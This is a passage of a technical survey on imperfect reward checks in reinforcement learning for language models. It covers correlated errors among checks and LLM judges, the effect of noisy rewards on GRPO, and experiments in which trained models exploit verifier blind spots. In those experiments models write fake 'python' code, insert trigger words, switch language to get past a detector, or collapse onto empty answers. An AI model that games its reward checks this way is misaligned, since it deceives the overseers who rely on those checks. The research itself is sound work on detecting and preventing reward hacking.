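Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the outputs is supposed to mask each team's mistakes. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

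Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

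Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Copying doesn't seem to explain this, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary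 testing may tend to miss the faults that programs share.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already put the idea of varying difficulty into a formula. For reward checks, let θ(x) be the share of all the checks that developers might build that would accept a particular wrong answer x. Two checks built separately both accept x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all wrong answers, this gives

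joint acceptance = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two error rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every wrong answer is equally hard to catch. So even if two developers work in isolation, their checks will tend to make the same mistakes. When one check accepts a wrong answer, that answer is probably hard to catch, so the next check is more likely to accept it too. In the blind-spot example, θ is 1 for 5% of wrong answers and 0.158 for the rest, so its variance is 0.034 and the joint acceptance is 0.04 + 0.034 = 0.074, as in the table.

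The variance matters most when failures are rare overall but concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. In the most extreme case, described in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996), each input causes either all components to fail or none, so adding a second component doesn't reduce failures.

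The formula assumes that both developers draw on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to developers who deliberately work in different ways. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

joint acceptance = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

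Two checks in series can have a lower joint F than independent checks would, because the covariance between their errors, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of all wrong answers hard-code the expected outputs and the other half contain subtle bugs. Checks built by one method accept 35% of the first kind and 5% of the second, and checks built by another method do the reverse, so every check has an F of 0.20. If the two checks were independent, their joint F would be 0.04. It is 0.0625 when both are built by the same method and 0.0175 when they are built by different methods.

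Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warned that the more unusual method may produce components so much worse that they cancel the benefit of diversity, and that using different methods can even make a two-of-three system less reliable. Still, if two methods are equally good on average, combining them in series should give a lower F than using either one twice. A series stack works best with methods that miss different hacks but reject the same right answers.

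Redundancy can still help when checks share faults. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the two-of-three systems that could be built from Knight and Leveson's programs were on average ten times more reliable than single programs. But results varied widely, and some of these systems did worse than some single programs. Developers therefore have to measure how often the checks in their own stack make the same mistakes.

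### Panels of language-model judges

One way to try to diversify checks is to use language models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main dataset had 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. By that standard, the judges were wrong on 28 to 36% of the pairs.

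The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey sampling, where k is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

When judges' votes are correlated, their average is as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent votes, called the number of effective votes. Nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges' votes, so even an unlimited number of such judges would amount to only about 2.6.

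A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the vote was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They all chose the same label for 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

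Ambiguous sentences account for some of the overlap, since people also disagreed about many of the pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Using different companies' models helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the two most correlated models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

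Effective votes apply to a panel that votes, and they can make a series stack look better than it is. By the same formula, the three checks with the 5% blind spot have 2.1 effective votes among wrong answers, but their F is 0.054, higher than the 0.040 of two fully independent checks. Kohli's correlations also combine errors of every kind, but a developer of a series stack needs to know W and R separately.

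Using better models as checks may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors in a panel of 15 models answering multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

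Kohli also tried three other ways of combining the votes. One gave more weight to the more accurate judges, and another, the Dawid-Skene method, estimated each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges erred independently. The third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the majority vote on another.

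*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its method treats the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared biases, such as a preference for long answers, and tries to separate the two without knowing the right answers. With 11 to 20 fairly small models as judges on 12 datasets, the method reduced the average scoring error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. On the dataset with the largest reduction, though, simply averaging the judges' scores achieved about 70% of the improvement.

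The percentages in the two papers measure different things. Kohli's best stable result closed 10.5% of the gap, which reduced the panel's error rate by only about 7%. If CARE's 27% reduction carried over to Kohli's main dataset, it would close about a third of the gap, which is clearly better. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as other methods because the correlations extend across model families, but did not test it.

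Zhao and colleagues also tested the judges on a mistake they share, accepting empty answers. They gave the judges six kinds of empty answer, such as the word "Solution" on its own, along with the correct reference answer. Majority votes accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the kind. CARE accepted none of the answers of two kinds, but still accepted 37% to 50% of the other four kinds. It assumes that the strongest pattern the judges share reflects quality. Where that may not be true, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to tell quality from bias.

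## What do random errors in the reward do to learning?

Random errors bring the average rewards of right and wrong answers closer together. Rad and colleagues worked out how this affects training with GRPO. Their result depends only on F, N and the share of answers that are right, so it applies to a stack of checks as well as to a single check.

### From error rates to learning speed

Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a question are right. The check accepts a share T of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so the average reward is

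q = pT + (1 − p)F

Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is

σ = √(q(1 − q))

In a large group, the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses are close to q and σ. An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − q)/σ, and a rejected answer has −q/σ. A right answer passes with probability T and fails with probability 1 − T, so its average advantage is

[T(1 − q) − (1 − T)q]/σ = (T − q)/σ

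The same calculation for a wrong answer gives (F − q)/σ. Subtracting this from the average for right answers gives the advantage gap:

(T − q)/σ − (F − q)/σ = (T − F)/σ = J/σ

If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, the example check (F = 0.20, N = 0.05) gives q = 0.35 and σ = 0.477. Right answers then have an average advantage of +1.26 and wrong ones −0.31, a gap of 1.57. A perfect check would give a gap of 2.5.

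To get from the gap to the speed of learning, Rad and colleagues start with a simplified model that has only two options, a right answer and a wrong one. Each update changes the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap. Converting log-odds back to p brings in another factor of p(1 − p), so

rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. The last factor makes learning slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because few groups then contain both kinds of answer. If the model never produces a right answer, it learns nothing, however good the check is.

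Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, p rises towards 1 from any starting point above zero. If J is zero, the updates have no average direction and p only drifts at random. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse and p falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate", because random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

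A rule of thumb is that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect check. This is approximate because errors also change σ. The example check has a J of 0.75, but at p = 0.20 the model learns at 63% of the speed it would with a perfect check.

Wrongly rejecting right answers matters most late in training. If the check never does this, the standard deviation of the reward, σ, shrinks as the last wrong answers disappear, which enlarges the advantages. The share of wrong answers is then inversely proportional to the square of training time, so four times as much training cuts it to a sixteenth. If the check rejects some right answers (N > 0), σ stays above zero, and the same extra training cuts the share only to a quarter.

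Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts on individual answers and did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| F | N | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
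| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved, stayed the same or got worse, as the sign of J predicts. But at J = −0.1 it collapsed much faster than the formula implies. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and received no reward, lowering J further. The runs were too short to show whether noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones.

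### What the formula assumes

The formula treats each question separately. It assumes random errors with fixed rates, independent rollouts, large groups and small updates. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, has no first-order effect under those conditions. The "rate, not fate" conclusion also requires unlimited training and no KL penalty.

A KL penalty grows as the model's distribution over answers moves away from that of the starting model. Improvement stops where the penalty balances the pull of the reward. In the version that El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyzed, this happens where

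ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + J/(βσ)

Here p₀ is the share of right answers at the start and β is the strength of the penalty. They proved that random errors always lower this final level. For example, a model that starts at 20% right, with β = 1, ends at 68% with a perfect check, 54% with one example check and 58% with three in series. More training would not remove these differences.

A fixed training budget has a similar effect. If every run stops after the same number of steps, a model that learns more slowly ends with lower accuracy, even if it would have caught up later.

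### Strict stacks early and late in training

The table gives J/σ for the running example's stacks, still assuming that the checks err independently. The values are calculated from the formula, not measured in training runs. Within each column, the factor [p(1 − p)]² is the same for every stack, so the ratio of two stacks' gaps equals the ratio of their learning speeds.

| Stack | 2% right | 20% right | 50% right | 90% right |
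|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 2.27 |
| Two in series | 3.71 | 2.11 | 1.73 | 2.23 |
| Three in series | 5.44 | 2.22 | 1.71 | 2.03 |
| Two of three | 2.72 | 1.98 | 1.79 | 3.02 |
| Three in parallel | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 2.32 |
| Perfect check | 7.14 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.33 |

A model learns 41% faster from a stack of three checks in series than from one check when 80% of its answers are wrong, but 11% slower when 10% are wrong. The single check becomes faster once about 76% of answers are right. Early in training, much of the variation in rewards comes from accepted wrong answers, and the stack removes nearly all of these. Later, the model gives few wrong answers, and most of the variation comes from right answers that the stack rejects. By the formula, the stack needs 7% less training than one check to go from 20% to 90% right, but 29% more to go from 90% to 99%.

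The late disadvantage depends on the size of the groups. In a small group, all the answers often get the same reward, and the model then learns nothing from that group. For a group of any size, the same derivation gives a gap of J × s/σ², where s is the average standard deviation within a group.

| Group size | One check, 90% right | Three in series, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.70 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 2.02 | 1.92 |
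| Very large | 2.27 | 2.03 |

With eight rollouts, the single check accepts every answer in 34% of groups and the stack does so in 13%, which is enough to cancel the single check's advantage. When 20% of answers are right, the stack stays ahead in groups of eight too, by 1.82 to 1.44.

If all errors were random, a developer using large groups could start with a strict stack and loosen it as the model improves. But real checks also make systematic errors, and loosening the stack gives the model more of them to exploit.

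### How much random error training has tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result in randomly chosen groups, choosing again each time a question came up. With flips in up to 20% of groups, the average score late in training was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty; at 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Performance dropped quickly above 30%. The best score during training averaged 90.0% with clean rewards, 81.7% with flips in 40% of groups and 59.9% with flips in 50%. The untrained model scored 48.7%.

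Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size. If a fraction e of groups is flipped, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the clean one. With 20% of groups flipped, the model gets 60% of the clean signal on average, so the correct updates outweigh the reversed ones.

Flips of individual answers did more damage than flips of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, individual-answer flips lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, flips of individual test results lowered it to 85.4%, and whole-group flips lowered it to 89.1%. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the result agrees with the formula. For an all-or-nothing reward on a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, 10% whole-group flips leave 80% of the advantage gap. Flipping individual answers leaves only 62%, because it also makes the rewards within each group more varied.

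In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards question by question while training with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, it didn't learn. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

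Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K's grade-school word problems and flipped verdicts answer by answer. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from clean rewards. With 30% flipped, two runs achieved 61% and 83%, but these were measured earlier in training and on different questions. Hou argues that dividing by the rewards' standard deviation exactly cancels the loss of signal. Under Rad and colleagues' formula it doesn't, because flips also increase the standard deviation. When 20% of answers are right, 10% flips reduce the gap between the average normalized rewards of right and wrong answers from 2.5 to 1.82. The loss in accuracy may be small because the clean run was already levelling off, which gave the slower run time to catch up.

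El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses on the same dataset. They also flipped individual answers, but mostly trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With this variant, the advantage gap is J.

| F | N | J | Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
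| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how the studies flipped rewards may explain part of the disagreement between their results. Plesner and colleagues' main experiment and Lv and colleagues' runs treated answers to the same question consistently, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual answers, which scrambled the comparison within each group. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hou also flipped individual answers and found little loss at 10%.

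The training setup also affects how much noise lowers accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without clipping. All three choices can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so the setup probably caused part of the drop in accuracy.

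El Mansouri and colleagues' own correction supports this view. If F and N are known, it replaces each reward with (reward − F)/J, whose average equals the true reward. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting F has no effect because the algorithm already subtracts the group mean. The correction therefore only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty without identifying any wrong verdict. At F = 0.10 and N = 0.20, this raised Qwen3-0.6B from 69.4% to 71.2% and Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%. The Llama result is above the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards, so the original settings may have limited the clean run too.

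Neither Llama nor Qwen models are consistently more robust to these errors. Llama was less robust in Lv and colleagues' experiments, but El Mansouri and colleagues found the opposite on MATH, a set of competition problems. With F = 0.30 and N = 0.40, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4.

Some Qwen results may be poor evidence of how rewards affect learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the formula predicts no improvement. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may have amplified habits that the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them. High accuracy after training with noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence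 that learning tolerates the noise when a Qwen model is tested on an old benchmark.

This tolerance for random errors does not necessarily extend to errors with a pattern. According to a blog post from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), training on wrong reference answers lowered test accuracy by more than 9%.

### Which error costs more at the same J?

J gives both kinds of error equal weight, but σ does not. Compare a check that only accepts wrongly, with F = 1 − J, and one that only rejects wrongly, with N = 1 − J. Their reward variances, σ², differ by

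σ²(rejects wrongly) − σ²(accepts wrongly) = (2p − 1) × J × (1 − J)

When fewer than half of the answers are right, this is negative, so the check that wrongly rejects answers has the smaller σ and the larger advantage gap. When more than half are right, the order reverses. Wrong acceptances therefore slow learning more than wrong rejections do on questions the model usually gets wrong, and less on questions it usually gets right.

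Rad and colleagues' two settings with J = 0.3 fit this pattern. The model solved well under half of the problems throughout, and it reached 16.0% with only wrong rejections but 14.6% with only wrong acceptances. With their group size of eight, the gap at the model's starting accuracy is 0.75 with only wrong rejections and 0.60 with only wrong acceptances. Rad and colleagues link the difference in results to the late-training rates, but by those rates the check with only wrong acceptances should have done better, and it did worse.

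On GSM8K, El Mansouri and colleagues got the opposite result with two real reward models. AceMath-7B-RM, which errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, has a J of 0.59. Llama3.1-8B-ORM has a J of only 0.46 (F = 0.22, N = 0.32), but training with it produced better results. Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% with Llama3.1-8B-ORM and 52.5% with AceMath, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 72.6% and 70.9%. The trained models solved more than half of these problems, and in that range the formula makes wrong rejections more harmful. But the formula still gives AceMath the larger gap at every level of accuracy, so random errors can't explain the result. The error rates were measured on artificially corrupted answers and may be misleading, and the reward models' errors probably depend on the content of the answers.

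Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their design can't show which error is worse. For each group, they randomly decided whether to reject all passing results and, separately, whether to accept all failing ones. If only one of these happens, every reward in the group is the same and the model learns nothing from it. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so any difference between swapped settings is due to chance.

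In this experiment, with error rates of 5% and 50%, the best score was 89.6% when the higher rate applied to wrong rejections and 87.8% when it applied to wrong acceptances. With rates of 15% and 50%, the order reversed, with 86.0% when the higher rate applied to wrong rejections and 88.6% when it applied to wrong acceptances. Differences of 2 or 3 points between single runs are therefore weak evidence about which error is worse.

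### When one check's errors cluster within a group

The formula assumes that wrong verdicts on rollouts in the same group are independent. But rollouts for the same question often have answers in the same form. If a check can't parse fractions and the answer is a fraction, it may reject every right answer in the group.

In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a check's errors on two answers in the same group. The data were 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. A smaller set of groups from a 7B model gave a correlation of 0.66. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, eight answers with a correlation of 0.53 carry as much information about the check's errors as 1.70 independent answers, and no group size could raise this above 1.9. Averaging over more answers in a group therefore does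 little to cancel the errors.

Clustering depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.09 for answers ending in stray spaces. It was 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots.

Suppose a group has four right answers and four wrong ones, and the check wrongly rejects a quarter of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the rejections are independent, all four right answers lose their reward in only 0.4% of such groups, so the model still learns something from nearly every group. If the rejections cluster completely, all four lose their reward in 25% of groups, and the other 75% get correct rewards. The average advantage gap is similar in the two cases, at 1.57 for independent errors and 1.50 for clustered ones. But if the check fails on the same questions every time, the model never learns anything from a quarter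 of the questions, however many rollouts it samples.

This also explains why Plesner and colleagues found whole-group errors fairly harmless. They drew new flips every time a question came up, so answers to a question that were graded wrongly once would usually be graded correctly later. By contrast, a real check that can't parse a fraction will make the same error every time that fraction appears.

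Xin's correlation probably overstates the check's own effect, because hard and easy questions have different error rates, and pooling them creates a correlation even if the errors on each question are independent. Xin acknowledges this but did not separate the two effects. Switching between the rule-based checks in the study also made little practical difference, changing the sign of an answer's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

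According to Xin, adding more checks to a majority vote doesn't address this kind of clustering. That is true if the checks fail on the same forms of answer, but if they fail on different forms, the effect depends on how the developer combines them. In parallel, a check that reads fractions correctly can restore the reward on every question where another check misreads them. In series, a check that can't read fractions and one that can't read intervals would leave the model with nothing to learn from either kind of question.

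## What happens when the model can find what every check wrongly accepts?

F measured before training covers only the wrong answers the model gives at that point, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. In a series stack, most kinds of wrong answer fail at least one check, so the kinds that become more common are those that every check wrongly accepts.

### How F rises in the running example

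Take the three example checks in series, with the blind spot described earlier. The stack accepts every wrong answer in the blind spot and about 0.4% of the others. If b is the share of wrong answers that fall in the blind spot, then

F = b + (1 − b) × 0.004

At the start b is 5% and F is 0.054. F is 0.50 when b reaches 50%, and 0.90 when b reaches 90%.

How far b moves depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a standard result about training with a KL penalty of strength β. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the answer's average reward, which in the example is 1 for a blind-spot answer, 0.857 for a right answer and 0.004 for any other wrong answer. The table applies the formula to a model that starts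 with 20% right answers, assuming that the stack rejects right answers at random. A larger 1/β means a weaker penalty, so the reward has more influence.

| 1/β | Right | In the blind spot | Other wrong answers | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 20% | 4% | 76% | 0.054 |
| 2 | 51% | 14% | 35% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | under 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 20 | 22% | 78% | under 0.1% | 1.00 |

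By the third row, F has risen from 0.054 to 0.88, but accuracy has also more than tripled. F is calculated only over wrong answers, and the ones that the stack catches have mostly disappeared. A high F late in training therefore doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

Accuracy peaks just before the third row, where F overtakes T and J turns negative. It then falls because a blind-spot answer always gets the reward, while a right answer gets it only 86% of the time. If the stack never rejected a right answer, the formula would keep right answers and blind-spot answers at their starting ratio of five to one, and accuracy would level off at 83%. Adding checks in series leaves fewer hacks that work, but it increases the remaining hacks' lead over right answers in the chance of getting the reward, from 0.05 with one check to 0.14 with three.

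The average reward rises in every row, even where accuracy falls. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness also eventually fell while acceptance and the share of hacks rose. The check's own records could not show whether correctness was rising or falling.

Measuring F before training gives little protection against this drift. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on searching reward checks for faults, warns that a measured false positive rate of zero holds only for the generated test cases. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of answers. In one study they cite, a verifier that worked without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one.

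### Errors planted in an arithmetic check

To track F during training, researchers need a task where they can also run a perfect check. Egashira and colleagues chose sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question. They set the difficulty so that both models answered about 20% of questions correctly at the start and about 90% after training with a perfect check. Then they repeated the training, planting one error in the check each time.

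| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, share right after training | OLMo3-7B, share right after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
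| Accepts every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts every answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm. A delayed run learns more slowly but ends near the accuracy of a clean run. A run that plateaus improves, then stops well short of that accuracy. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero. They class the random errors as delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the clean run when the check randomly rejected half of the model's correct answers.

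Systematic rejections also mostly caused delays. When the check rejected answers that used a common formula bracket, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. In the most extreme version, the check rejected every right answer in English, so N started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector with repetitive English words. Both then improved, though later than in a clean run. A model can avoid this kind of error by writing differently, but not if the check rejects every answer to some type of question.

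Accepting near misses produced a plateau. F rose to almost 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer earned the reward, so the groups contained no differences to learn from. The models kept what they had learned, because a nearly correct answer still requires most of the right calculation.

Models rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, while those rewarded for "python" wrote lines that looked like code and then made up an output instead of calculating it. The plateau and collapse also appeared in three repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

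### Which wrong acceptances a model exploits

The difference between the two words comes from what else changes when the model uses them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage. They score the answers with a perfect check, compute each answer's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that those answers are right more often than the others.

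They tested 51 three-word phrases this way, training OLMo once with each as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Share right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
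| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread through the answers, and the model plateaued. The phrase "reason step by" was common at the start and tended to appear in wrong answers, and the trained model kept repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in wrong answers, but it was rarer. Right answers without the phrase spread faster, the phrase disappeared, and accuracy ended close to that of a clean run.

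The first and third phrases were about equally common at the start, so the two faulty checks would have looked much alike in an audit of their error rates. But the model lost about a quarter of its accuracy with one check and nearly all of it with the other.

The model must also be able to find the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that fault did no harm. When a check accepted any answer within a certain length range, the models had trouble hitting the range. F mostly stayed below 0.3, and training was only delayed. Wider ranges were easier to hit and produced something closer to a plateau.

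Language-model judges have produced the same outcomes without planted errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge accepted phrases that merely announce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly onto empty answers, which took over within about 170 steps. All ten runs faced the same judge with the same blind spot, so even a good estimate of F before training couldn't have predicted which ones would collapse.

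### How often must an added check catch a hack?

The planted triggers described so far worked every time, but Egashira and colleagues also tested less reliable ones. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was almost as fast as with a perfect check. Lower reliability also improved the results for the triggers that had caused plateaus.

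The advantage formula suggests why. If a stack accepts a hack with probability a, the hack's average advantage is (a − q)/σ, where q is the average reward on the question. This is never negative for a hack that always works, but for one that works half the time it turns negative once q exceeds 0.5. The updates therefore start to suppress the less reliable hack once the model solves the question often enough.

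Adding a check to a stack may therefore remove the incentive for a hack even if the check doesn't catch it every time. Suppose a fourth check with N = 0.05 joins the three in the example. T falls from 0.857 to 0.815. If the new check catches half of the blind-spot answers, they earn 0.5 on average, well below the 0.815 for right answers. With a catch rate of just 19%, the two would earn about the same on average. But in the "python" runs, a trigger that failed 20% of the time still slowed training badly, so the catch rate should probably be higher.

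This reasoning holds only if the catches are random from one attempt to the next and the model can earn reward honestly. If the new check always catches half of the hack's variants and never catches the rest, the model can switch to the variants that always pass. On a question the model almost never solves, q stays low, and a hack that works half the time still earns the most reward. Egashira and colleagues made a single check's error less reliable, but did not train with a real second check.

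They did find a case where removing half of a check's wrong acceptances made training worse. The check accepted near misses on both sides of the correct value. When they changed it to accept only those above or only those below, fewer wrong answers passed, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided error steadily pushed the model towards answers that were too high or too low. Adding a second check in series that caught only overestimates would change the stack's errors in the same way, lowering the initial F and possibly the final accuracy.

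Planted rejections and acceptances can also interact. In one experiment, the check accepted any answer containing "Certainly" unless it was in English, in which case the check rejected it. This works like two checks in series. Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly". OLMo collapsed completely, although it had only plateaued under the "Certainly" rule alone.

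Using a perfect check on only some steps can also help. Running one on every tenth step, and the faulty check on the other nine, turned most plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect check on every second step. In most of these runs, F still rose to 1 because the models kept writing the trigger but combined it with correct answers, which satisfied both checks.

### Can an audit predict the damage before training?

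Egashira and colleagues concluded that average error rates can't predict what a faulty check will do. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that they say can predict it. They study a program that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the user's role and where the data would go. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a computer can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The model in training must explain a decision in a few sentences. Its true score is high if it names the features that mattered and no others.

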